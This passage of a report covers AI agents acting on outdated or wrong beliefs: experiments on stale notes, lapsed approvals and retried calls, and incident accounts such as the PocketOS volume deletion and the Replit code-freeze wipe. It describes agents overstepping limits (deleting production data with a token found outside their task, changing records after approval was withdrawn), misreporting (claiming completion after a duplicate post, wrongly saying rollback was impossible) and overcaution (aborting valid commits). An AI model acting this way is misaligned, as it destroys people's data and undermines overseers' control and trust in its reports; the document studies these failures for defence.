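An agent that has found the right database can still be wrong about it when it acts, because other people and programs can change it first. Agents leave more time for such changes than ordinary programs do. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies web-browsing agents, points out that a model may need seconds or longer to interpret a page and choose an action, and the action then applies to the page as it is by that time. The delay is much longer if the agent relies on a note it saved last week or waits overnight for an approval.

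### Outdated notes from earlier tasks

Coding agents often keep notes between tasks, such as which branches a project protects. Peng and colleagues looked for harm from outdated information in 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. They used a language model to look for cases where the agent learned a fact, later acted on it despite evidence that it no longer applied, and something visibly went wrong. The model found 60 possible cases, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order.

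Those 40 chains are only candidates. A model did the annotation, and most of the sessions come from one family of agents. Because the count is of chains, it doesn't mean that 40% of sessions went wrong. It shows that the problem occurs in ordinary work without anybody planting a false note.

Their system, StateWise, repairs notes before the agent acts on them. Suppose the shop's agent has a note that nobody uses `orders-test-old`, but a colleague connected a sales report to it yesterday. When the agent proposes deleting the database, StateWise would do the following:

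1. It looks for decision-critical notes by changing or removing one at a time and having the model plan again. The note about use is one if the agent stops proposing the deletion without it.
2. It verifies each note on which the action depends. A read-only query can show whether anything is connected to the database. For something only a person knows, such as whether the engineer still wants the data, StateWise asks.
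3. It corrects the stored note for this database only, and keeps the old version alongside the evidence for the change.
4. The agent plans again from the corrected notes, and a separate check compares the new plan with the facts, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If StateWise can't settle a note that matters, the agent stops.

Peng and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, 125 where the agent should act and 25 where it should stop. The table gives the results when they changed only the note that mattered for each task.

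| The note that matters | Correct and safe result | At least one unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

A single wrong note cut the success rate by more than half. Removing the note made the agent much safer but only slightly more successful, because the agent then lacked information the task required.

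StateWise also did better with a wrong note than the plain agent did with a correct one, so repairing notes can't explain all of its gain. With correct notes, the plain agent still failed 29 of the 125 tasks that called for an action. StateWise adds lookups, questions and another round of planning, which may well help it complete some of those tasks. Running StateWise on the same tasks with correct notes would show how much of the gain comes from this extra work.

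Simpler remedies did poorly. When the agent had to get approval for each action, it did nothing unsafe but got only 36.0% of the tasks right. Explaining the reason for each action along with the request raised this to 40.7%. Refusing a bad action leaves the bad note in place, so the agent has no better plan to offer next. On another set of 150 tasks, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the current system and refresh its information. It did so in 105 tasks, but it chose what to look at and got 42.0% right, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. An instruction like "check before you delete" is therefore weak, because an agent can check something and still miss the fact that has changed.

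The most important part of StateWise is the verification. Without it, the success rate fell by 78.7 percentage points and the agent completed none of the tasks that called for an action. Removing the final check of the new plan lowered the success rate by only 2.7 points. The corrections also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, with the conversation and files reset between tasks, the agent got 92.7% of the later tasks right when StateWise had repaired the note, and 1.0% when the note had not been repaired.

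The test conditions favoured StateWise. Peng and colleagues planted one wrong note at a time, simulated the developer's answers, and told StateWise which read-only queries could check which kinds of fact. An agent logged in to the wrong account would get a false answer from the query and could replace a correct note with a wrong one. Real changes also tend to affect several notes at once. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *STALE* that models struggle to recognise when a change in one fact should cast doubt on related ones.

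### Enforcing a record that may be wrong

Once a system has a record of the facts, its developer must decide whether to show the record to the agent or block any action that contradicts it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared these options in a simulated purchasing project. Over 44 turns, a user asks the agent to carry out steps such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. The agent should do each step once, after its prerequisites. The user also cancels a step, asks for some steps too early, and mentions finished steps in ways that could sound like new requests. A conversation counts as a success only if the agent makes no mistakes.

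The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, an open model, on projects with ten steps. Each figure comes from 128 conversations.

| How the record reaches the agent | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the conversation | 38% | 80% |
| As an accurate checklist at every turn | 55% | 80% |
| As an instruction for each request, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
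| As an instruction, plus a gate that refuses steps the record rules out | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agent often ignored correct information. In one conversation it noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. A gate works even if the agent ignores the information, so it helps weaker models most. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model tested, got all 32 of its conversations right from the conversation alone when it could reason and was told that each step happens once.

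However, the gate depends on an accurate record. Zhang and colleagues deliberately damaged the record by flipping steps between "done" and "not done" and deleting prerequisites. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per conversation, to 41% with about 1.9, and to 6% with about 6.5.

One step wrongly marked as done was enough to ruin a conversation, because the gate then blocked the real step as a repeat. Suppose the shop used such a gate and its record wrongly showed that the agent had backed up `orders-test-old`. The gate would block the real backup, then allow the deletion without one, because the deletion only requires the backup to be marked as done.

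The gate's record can be wrong even when nobody has damaged it, because a model builds it by reading the user's instructions and sometimes misreads them. Across ten sets of undamaged runs with Qwen3-235B behind the gate, the agent left 68 required steps undone, 35 of which the gate had wrongly recorded as blocked.

The gate also has to work out which step a request refers to, a form of target binding. When another model reworded the user's requests, the gate's accuracy at identifying the right step fell from 100% to almost 98%. The share of successful conversations fell further, from 100% to 78%, because a conversation contains many requests and one wrong match can make it fail. The checklist's results hardly changed, since it doesn't depend on this matching.

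Enforcement did the most harm on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices from ordinary text that something it meant to do later is now due. A gate that enforced its own judgement of what was due blocked about 22 choices per run by a smaller Qwen model, 17 of which were correct. The model scored 0.55 with the gate and 0.63 without it. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, where written policy settles most questions, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely broke the policy.

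A refusal can itself create a false belief. The gate reported each refusal only at the next turn, so in 70 of 86 refusals the smaller model's reply to the user read as though it had done the work. In the shop, the engineer might go home thinking the backup was finished. Reporting the refusal before the agent replied eliminated the problem without lowering the success rate.

### Repeating a call after an unclear result

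An agent's picture of a system can also go out of date when the agent acts and never learns whether the action worked. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and password changes, and made the result unclear in four ways. They ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

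| What made the result unclear | Proposed the same action again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The reply was ambiguous | 31% |
| The work passed to another agent, or the agent restarted | 24% |

This rate counts repeated requests, whether or not they caused harm. After a payment call times out, the agent often can't tell whether the payment went through. Repeating the call is right if it didn't, but causes a second payment if it did.

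Single-use permission may not prevent a second payment. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500. The authorization service issues a token that works once, and the transfer succeeds, but the message confirming it gets lost. The agent then requests permission again. The old token no longer works, but the service issues a new one for the same request. The agent transfers another $500 that the user didn't approve, even though each token was used only once.

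Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the user's confirmation, the exact action and how many times it may happen. When the agent asks again, the service finds that record instead of issuing a new right. Each retry also carries the same *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result. CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests and took 0.92 milliseconds on average. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did just as well, so a developer needs the lasting record but not this kind of token.

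CapLease depends on the systems around it. If the bank ignores the key, a crash between the transfer and its receipt can still lead to a second transfer. CapLease also has to recognise when two differently written calls mean the same thing. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. Finally, it relies on accurate tool descriptions. When the researchers labelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of the security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

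*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends a simpler approach: a wrapper that checks whether the action has already taken effect before repeating the call. This prevents many duplicates, but the check can run before a delayed request takes effect. In one run in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts and then published again. The original request went through late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported that it had completed the task. In another run, the same model had attached its own idempotency key to a Mastodon post, which made it safe to retry without checking.

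It is probably better for the harness, rather than the model, to manage these keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and a spare one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time, so only some models have this weakness. A harness that resends the original key avoids it.

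### Approvals that lapse during a task

Approvals go out of date too. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines eight production agents and shows on three agent systems that a user's consent can remain usable after the circumstances behind it have changed. Matching consent more closely to the action reduces the problem, but circumstances can still change between the consent and the action.

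Santos-Grueiro tested what models do when an approval lapses while they work. In 18 tasks, an agent reads records, prepares a change and writes it to a service. Its instructions permit the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still hold. Partway through, usually just after the agent prepared the change, the experiment withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent then got either no signal, a notice along with the result of its preparation, or no notice but a tool for checking the current status at any time. The service did not block unauthorised changes.

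The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorised change. Each model had 36 runs per condition. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter refused many of the requests to Claude Fable 5, so Fable's totals cover only the answered runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Queried the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
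| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

The no-signal column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools could not reveal the change, so a model that finished the task could not have detected that it was breaking the rule. The other 14 runs are a fairer test because rereading the record would have revealed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without authority in 8 of those 14 runs, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes the same behavior in tasks about moving people and goods, where models kept retrying a blocked route even though their tools had returned newer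 information.

The notice worked well because it reached the agent whether or not the agent checked for changes. Qwen still had 15 unauthorised completions, but in 12 of them it sent the preparation and the final write together, so the write went out before any notice could arrive.

The status tool, by contrast, helps only an agent that queries it after the change. An earlier query returns "approved", which is correct only until the change. GPT-5.6 Sol queried the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, so it had almost the same information as with a notice, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet did so in only 12 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 30 to 22. Gemma did so in 6 runs and Qwen in none, and their results barely changed.

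It's unclear why GPT-5.6 Sol looked so much more often, because the models differed in tool format and settings as well as training, and each task ran only once per condition. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, so a general tendency not to act doesn't explain the difference. Fable's figures call for more caution because its refusals depended on the task, so the runs it answered are not a random sample.

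In a narrower experiment, the model received a report on whether its evidence was still valid and had to commit or abort at once, without checking again. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 cases where the report marked the evidence invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed in only 4, but it was too cautious when nothing was wrong, aborting all 54 of those cases and giving the need to check again as its reason. Checking again would have been sensible, so a developer who gives an agent a warning should also give it a way to find out more.

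### Unauthorised changes that count as successes

Benchmarks can miss unauthorised changes. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from the customer-service benchmark tau-bench (changing an address, returning an order and cancelling an order) and added a permission that the account's owner could withdraw. In one condition, the permission was withdrawn immediately before the agent's first change, and nothing blocked the change.

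Five models made three attempts each, and in 13 of the 15 attempts the agent completed the task without permission. The official scorer gave all 13 full credit because it compares the final database with the expected one, and the database doesn't record the permission. These runs don't show anything about the models' judgement, because the withdrawal came too late for them to notice. When a status query revealed the withdrawal, every model that made the query left the account alone, and the scorer counted those runs as failures. A team that tuned its agent to this score would reward it for ignoring the withdrawal.

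An experiment with a software release shows the same gap in a version check. Santos-Grueiro had the models use the coding agent OpenHands to fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library. The agent had to edit the code, test it and publish it to production. After the agent had read the approval for production, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval without telling the agent.

With a check only on the version of the code in the repository, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 of their releases to production without approval. The code passed its tests each time, and the version check passed because nobody else had changed the repository.

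When the publishing service also checked the approval, it refused all 12 revoked releases that these models attempted and accepted all 12 releases in runs where no approval had been withdrawn. After a refusal, the agents published to a separate staging area in 11 runs and stopped in one. They had separate approval for staging, and their instructions named it as the fallback, which weakens this as evidence of good judgement. None of the three models checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

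LangChain runs an approved call without giving the model another turn, so an agent may have no chance to notice a change made while the call waited for approval. Santos-Grueiro changed relevant facts during that wait in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 of the waiting writes, which telling the model to be careful could not have prevented.

An agent can also make its own approval stale. In another LangChain test, all five models grouped two changes to a ticket into one message, and a person approved both at version 7. The first change raised the ticket to version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain applied both anyway. With the approval check in place, the service refused the second change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma then read the ticket again and got fresh approval, Fable resent the change and got fresh approval, and Sonnet read the ticket and stopped.

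### CommitGate in operation

The check in these trials was Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate. Suppose two engineers have each approved the deletion of `db-7041`, and the agent sends both approval identifiers with its request. CommitGate takes the approvals one at a time, looks up the current facts, and applies the validity condition to each approval with its own evidence. It sends the deletion to the database service as soon as one approval passes, and refuses if both fail.

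When the database service makes the final check as part of the deletion, it rechecks both approvals, not just the one CommitGate picked. If the engineer who gave that approval has withdrawn it but the other approval is still valid, the deletion should go ahead. A service that rechecked only the approval CommitGate picked would refuse it.

When a separate service holds the approvals, the database service uses a reservation instead. Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation with simpler checks in 300 runs on a ticket system. The ticket's version stayed the same throughout, and only the approval changed.

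| Check before the write | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check | Another approval still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| The ticket's version only | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Rereading the approval and the ticket, then writing | Refused | Applied | Applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused | Applied |

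Every repetition gave the same result because the model had written the request before the approval changed, so the table compares checks rather than models. Rereading both records is worth doing, but it leaves an interval before the write when either can change. CommitGate closed that interval in these runs because the withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. After that, a withdrawal may not take effect until the reservation expires.

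CommitGate took on average between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer to make the initial decision than a simpler program that made the same decision from the same evidence. This difference doesn't measure how much time approval checks would add to a service that has none. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the seconds that a model may take to choose an action.

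More writes are refused when many agents try to change the same thing. When 16 workers tried to update one ticket at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the successful update had raised the version number. Those refusals were correct under the policy, but each of the 15 workers then needed a new approval. In the LangChain trials, the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so every model had three or four writes refused unnecessarily after somebody changed a field that was irrelevant to the decision.

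### Why the protected path had no violations

Santos-Grueiro reports no unauthorised changes on the protected path in the service study, and describes this as true by construction. The study's scoring program labels a change as unauthorised if the owners' records show that the rule did not hold at the moment of the change. The protected service checks the same rule against the same records at the same moment, and refuses the change if the rule fails. Barring a programming error, the service therefore never makes a change that the scoring program would label as unauthorised, whichever model sends the request.

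The zero result is useful for testing the software, but it doesn't measure how much harm CommitGate would prevent in a working company. The LangChain trials test the software more strictly, because Santos-Grueiro wrote their scoring program without using CommitGate's code. The scoring program agreed with the service on all 25 scripted runs. In a larger set of runs where the models chose their own tool calls, the service applied all 62 writes that had a current approval and refused the other 69.

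The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative, because the design doesn't determine it. In 42 of each model's protected runs in the service study, the agent had a permitted way to finish, for example by reading the new version of a record and preparing the change again. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of them, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 runs where its provider didn't refuse a request. Sonnet never made an unauthorised change when it got a notice, but it gave up on many tasks it could have completed properly.

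A different policy can give a very different result. Santos-Grueiro cites a competing study by Shu, which found that 44.5% of changes were invalid in its own reimplementation of a similar gate, with a different policy and receiving system. If the shop's policy didn't cover whether anybody uses a database, a scoring program that used the same policy would record deleting a database in daily use as authorised.

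## Incidents in which agents with working credentials were mistaken about the system

In an experiment, researchers know which record was the right one and what the agent was allowed to do. After an accident at a company, someone has to reconstruct both, often from what the agent wrote about itself and the account of someone who just lost their data. The PocketOS case is unusually well documented because the customer and the hosting company each published an account.

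### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder described what happened in a post on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service where developers try out changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at the hosting company Railway. This required an access token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes.

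The agent sent Railway a single request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared along with it. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. By Saturday, some of its customers had no records for the people arriving to collect cars, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also reports. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement. Tom's Hardware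 had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a Railway blog post by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane about the request and how the agent got the token, but differs on token limits and backups. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. A token limited to staging would probably have protected the production database. Crane was still partly right, because apart from logins for third-party apps, none of the listed tokens is limited to an operation such as managing domains.

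Wiping a volume deletes all its backups, according to the Railway documentation that Crane quotes. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. The recovery supports this, but on the Saturday nobody at Railway could tell Crane whether recovery would work.

Some press accounts differ from both. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS gave the agent access to Railway and that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". Such a command would have given the agent some authority to delete things, but Crane mentions none in his post and says the agent found the token itself. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that the company was using the agent on live infrastructure and permanently lost the data from the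 months since the old backup. Crane says the task was in staging, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both say the data has been recovered.

The two first-hand accounts are more reliable on these points, although neither is neutral. Crane was in the middle of a crisis and had contacted lawyers, and Railway's post promotes its own tools for agents. The accounts agree about the request, the token and the lack of any instruction to delete, which makes them more credible.

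### How both checks failed at PocketOS

The request passed Railway's permission check because the token was valid and allowed its holder to delete volumes. But nobody at PocketOS had approved this deletion. The agent deleted a database with a token that PocketOS had created for managing domains, much as Tymshare's compiler overwrote billing records with permission it had been given for writing a statistics file.

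The agent also appears to have been wrong about the volume, as it later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It is unclear from either account where the agent got the identifier, or whether staging and production shared the volume. Either way, looking up which environments used the volume should have shown that it held production data.

If the agent had done that lookup, it might have looked for a separate staging volume and deleted that instead. PocketOS would have lost much less, but the agent would still have deleted something without permission. A permission check that required a grant for this particular deletion would have stopped both mistakes.

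Railway's main remedy was to delay deletion. A volume deleted through the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent's request used an older route without the delay. Railway has since added the delay to that route and to the deletion of backups. Elsewhere, Abdelwahab outlines a deletion program that delays by default.

The delay makes a deletion final later, but it doesn't add either check. It gives people time to notice a mistake, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less with an archive that nobody opens for months. It also doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. The person who replied said this was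 a very different case, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume.

### A production database used as a disposable one

Three months later, Claude Opus 5 erased the contents of a production database that its user had deliberately connected it to. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) dates this to 28 July. The user, a developer, reported it on Reddit, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the details.

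The developer was reworking a personal website that compares software tools. He connected the agent to the site's live database at the hosting company Supabase, and let it read the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing databases, that compares two versions of a database's structure. One of the command's settings takes the address of a *shadow database*, a disposable database that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's history of changes. The agent entered the live database's address there.

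Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, its reviews and almost 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the project's outdated history of changes did not include them. The agent stopped to check for damage and then told the developer what it had done. He recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing that the address belonged to the production database but not that Prisma would empty it, since comparing two structures sounds harmless. Checking only whether the agent had the right address might not have caught this second mistake, but a check that blocked the use of the production address as a shadow database would have caught both.

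In Prisma's own post about such accidents, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the tools more than the agents. Madden confirms that older versions of Prisma emptied the shadow database on every run without requiring confirmation. The post advertises Prisma 8, which works out changes without a shadow database. Prisma 8 also records the version of each database's structure in that database and rejects changes planned for a different version.

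The version record is a conditional write, which Madden presents as protection against a wrong connection. It protects only if the two databases have different versions. If the shop's test and production databases have the same structure, as they might well just after a release, a change planned for test would also pass the version check on production. Like CommitGate, Prisma's check can't stop an agent that connects directly with the database's credentials, as Madden acknowledges.

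### A cleanup that removed the live site

An agent can also be misled by an accurate record. Alexey Grigorev wanted a second website to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, the course site he runs, and went ahead although Claude Code advised against it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* recounts the incident, drawing on his post-mortem.

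Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what already exists in a state file. He forgot to provide this file, so Claude began creating duplicates of existing resources. He stopped it halfway, had it identify the duplicates, and then supplied the file, expecting it to continue removing them. Claude instead relied on the file and ran Terraform's "destroy" operation. The file also covered the live course site, so Terraform deleted the site, its database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had relied on as backups. Amazon restored the data in about a day.

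Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop that confused the automation about what was "real" and safe to delete. By the time of the deletion, however, the agent had the correct record but had not connected it to Grigorev's request, which covered only the duplicates. Comparing Terraform's deletion list with the duplicates the agent had just identified would have revealed the problem. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs destructive operations himself.

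### A television season and a disputed cause

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a reality show. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The channel, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

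TV4's explanation changed over time. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first blamed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently, and that the main problem was a failed backup. TV4 later said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again.

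The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* mentions the agent in its headline and reports TV4's denial further down. No public account describes the agent's task, the command that deleted the files, or what anyone believed about the files. The case should not count as a confirmed agent failure unless better evidence appears.

### Two cases from July 2025

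The first such deletion to get wide attention involved Replit, a service that builds software with an agent. The agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. It apologized for "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*) and said the database had appeared to be empty. Nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. Replit then began separating its customers' development and production databases.

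In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then tried to move the files one at a time into the missing folder. Windows renamed each file to the folder's name instead, so each file overwrote the one before. Gupta had asked for the move, so no permission check would have helped. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have exposed the mistake.

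The table sets the cases side by side. The beliefs are inferences from the agents' commands and later statements.

| Case | What the agent apparently believed | What was true | Was it permitted? | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting the volume would affect only staging | The volume held production data | No; the token worked, but nobody had granted the deletion | Permission check on this deletion, or state check on the volume |
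| Opus 5 and Supabase | The database was disposable, or the command would not empty it | It was the production database, and the command emptied it | The agent could run commands and change the structure; nobody asked it to erase data | State check on the address and the command's effect |
| Grigorev | Everything in the state file should go before the rebuild | The file included the live course site | He allowed Terraform commands, but only wanted duplicates removed | State check of the deletion list, or a grant for the duplicates only |
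| Television edit | Unknown | The edit is gone; an agent's role is disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Replit | The database was empty | It held live data | No; a freeze was in force | Permission check that enforced the freeze |
| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | It did not | Yes | State check after creating the folder |

### What collections of incidents can show

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker's involvement. Cyera sells products for controlling agents' access to data, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers see such accidents as common. That is a reason to be careful about treating the number of cases as a measure of risk, though not a reason to think the cases are false.

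Calculating a failure rate from the 188 cases would require knowing how many risky actions they came from, which the collection doesn't record. If there were 200,000, about one in a thousand went wrong, and if there were 200 million, about one in a million did. The true number of failures is also unknown, because companies have little reason to publicise accidents they can quietly repair, and a nine-second deletion with a written confession gets far more attention than a wrong calendar entry.

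Someone counting known incidents from articles could count the same accident several times if they didn't check which articles describe the same event. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Opus 5 deletion, two of which are secondary accounts. One of those dates the event to early August, although Antipov had written about it on 30 July.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer in that case complained that weaker models had worked on the same project and never erased the database. This is weak evidence about whether Opus 5 is more dangerous, because the earlier models may have had less access or never run a command that needed a shadow database.

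Incident reports are much better evidence of how an accident can happen. The PocketOS incident alone is enough to show that a token created for web domains could delete a production database at a commercial provider. A report can also reveal a fault that the provider can repair, such as Railway's missing delay. Both findings rest on the request and the provider's records, so they don't depend on the agent's explanation.

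### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and called the reply a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle" it was given. Many articles quoted this as an explanation of the accident, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

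The model generates its answer to such a question from the conversation so far, which includes its earlier commands but no separate record of why it chose them. The conversation may also include reasoning the model wrote before acting, but that reasoning is generated too and may leave out what actually influenced the choice. A confession is therefore the model's interpretation of its own log. It can be correct, but it needs the same checking as anyone else's interpretation.

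Some of the PocketOS agent's statements are easy to check, while the most important one is not.

| Statement | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages |
| It had not read Railway's documentation on volumes | The log of its tool calls |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Perhaps reasoning written before the request; the later statement alone does not establish it |

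The third statement is the main evidence that the agent had a false belief. It is consistent with the agent's task, since the agent was working on a problem in staging. But the model may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to, and may have produced the guess only when Crane asked for a reason. The distinction makes little difference to preventing a repeat, because the same lookup would address both a wrong assumption and a missing one. It matters more to anyone using the case as evidence about what models believe.

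In its confession, the agent also claims a clearer breach of the rules than the quoted text supports. The rule it cites forbids destructive git commands, which act on a code project's history, unless the user asks for them. The command that deleted the database volume was not a git command. The agent reasonably argued that the deletion was even worse than what the rule forbids, but a developer who relied on the confession might conclude that the rule already covered databases.

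The Replit case gives a stronger reason for caution. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. He tried it anyway and it worked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", as a person might, but the word alone doesn't show that anything like panic affected the model. Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it, and replied, "Sorry, typo", which doesn't explain why it chose the wrong directory.

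Some reports rely almost entirely on the agent's own account of what went wrong. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity found an entire database empty after stopping a command. The agent said it had tried to reset an administrator's password and deleted everything in the process. The empty database is good evidence of a loss, but the stated cause comes only from the agent.

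Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a better method. The investigators read every database-related file in their automated release process and found that it could run only two commands on production, both safe. One of them would have left records in a particular table, but the state of the database did not match. They concluded that the wipe came from a separate session, in which a Prisma command had read production credentials from a settings file. An AI helped with the diagnosis, but the investigators could test its conclusion against the files and the database.

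An agent's own report can still be useful immediately after an accident. The Opus 5 agent promptly told the developer that it had destroyed the data, and he could confirm this by looking at the database. To find out why, the shop would need the harness to save the exact request, the resolved identifier and every lookup result before the agent deletes anything.

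## Incidents in which agents took real organisations for simulated ones

An agent can also be wrong about whether the systems it is working on are real. In July 2026, after another AI laboratory disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

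### What Anthropic told the models

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure how well its models can hack, so it runs them without the filters that block such work in its released products. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments.

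Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | What it did once there were signs that this was real |
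|---|---|---|---|
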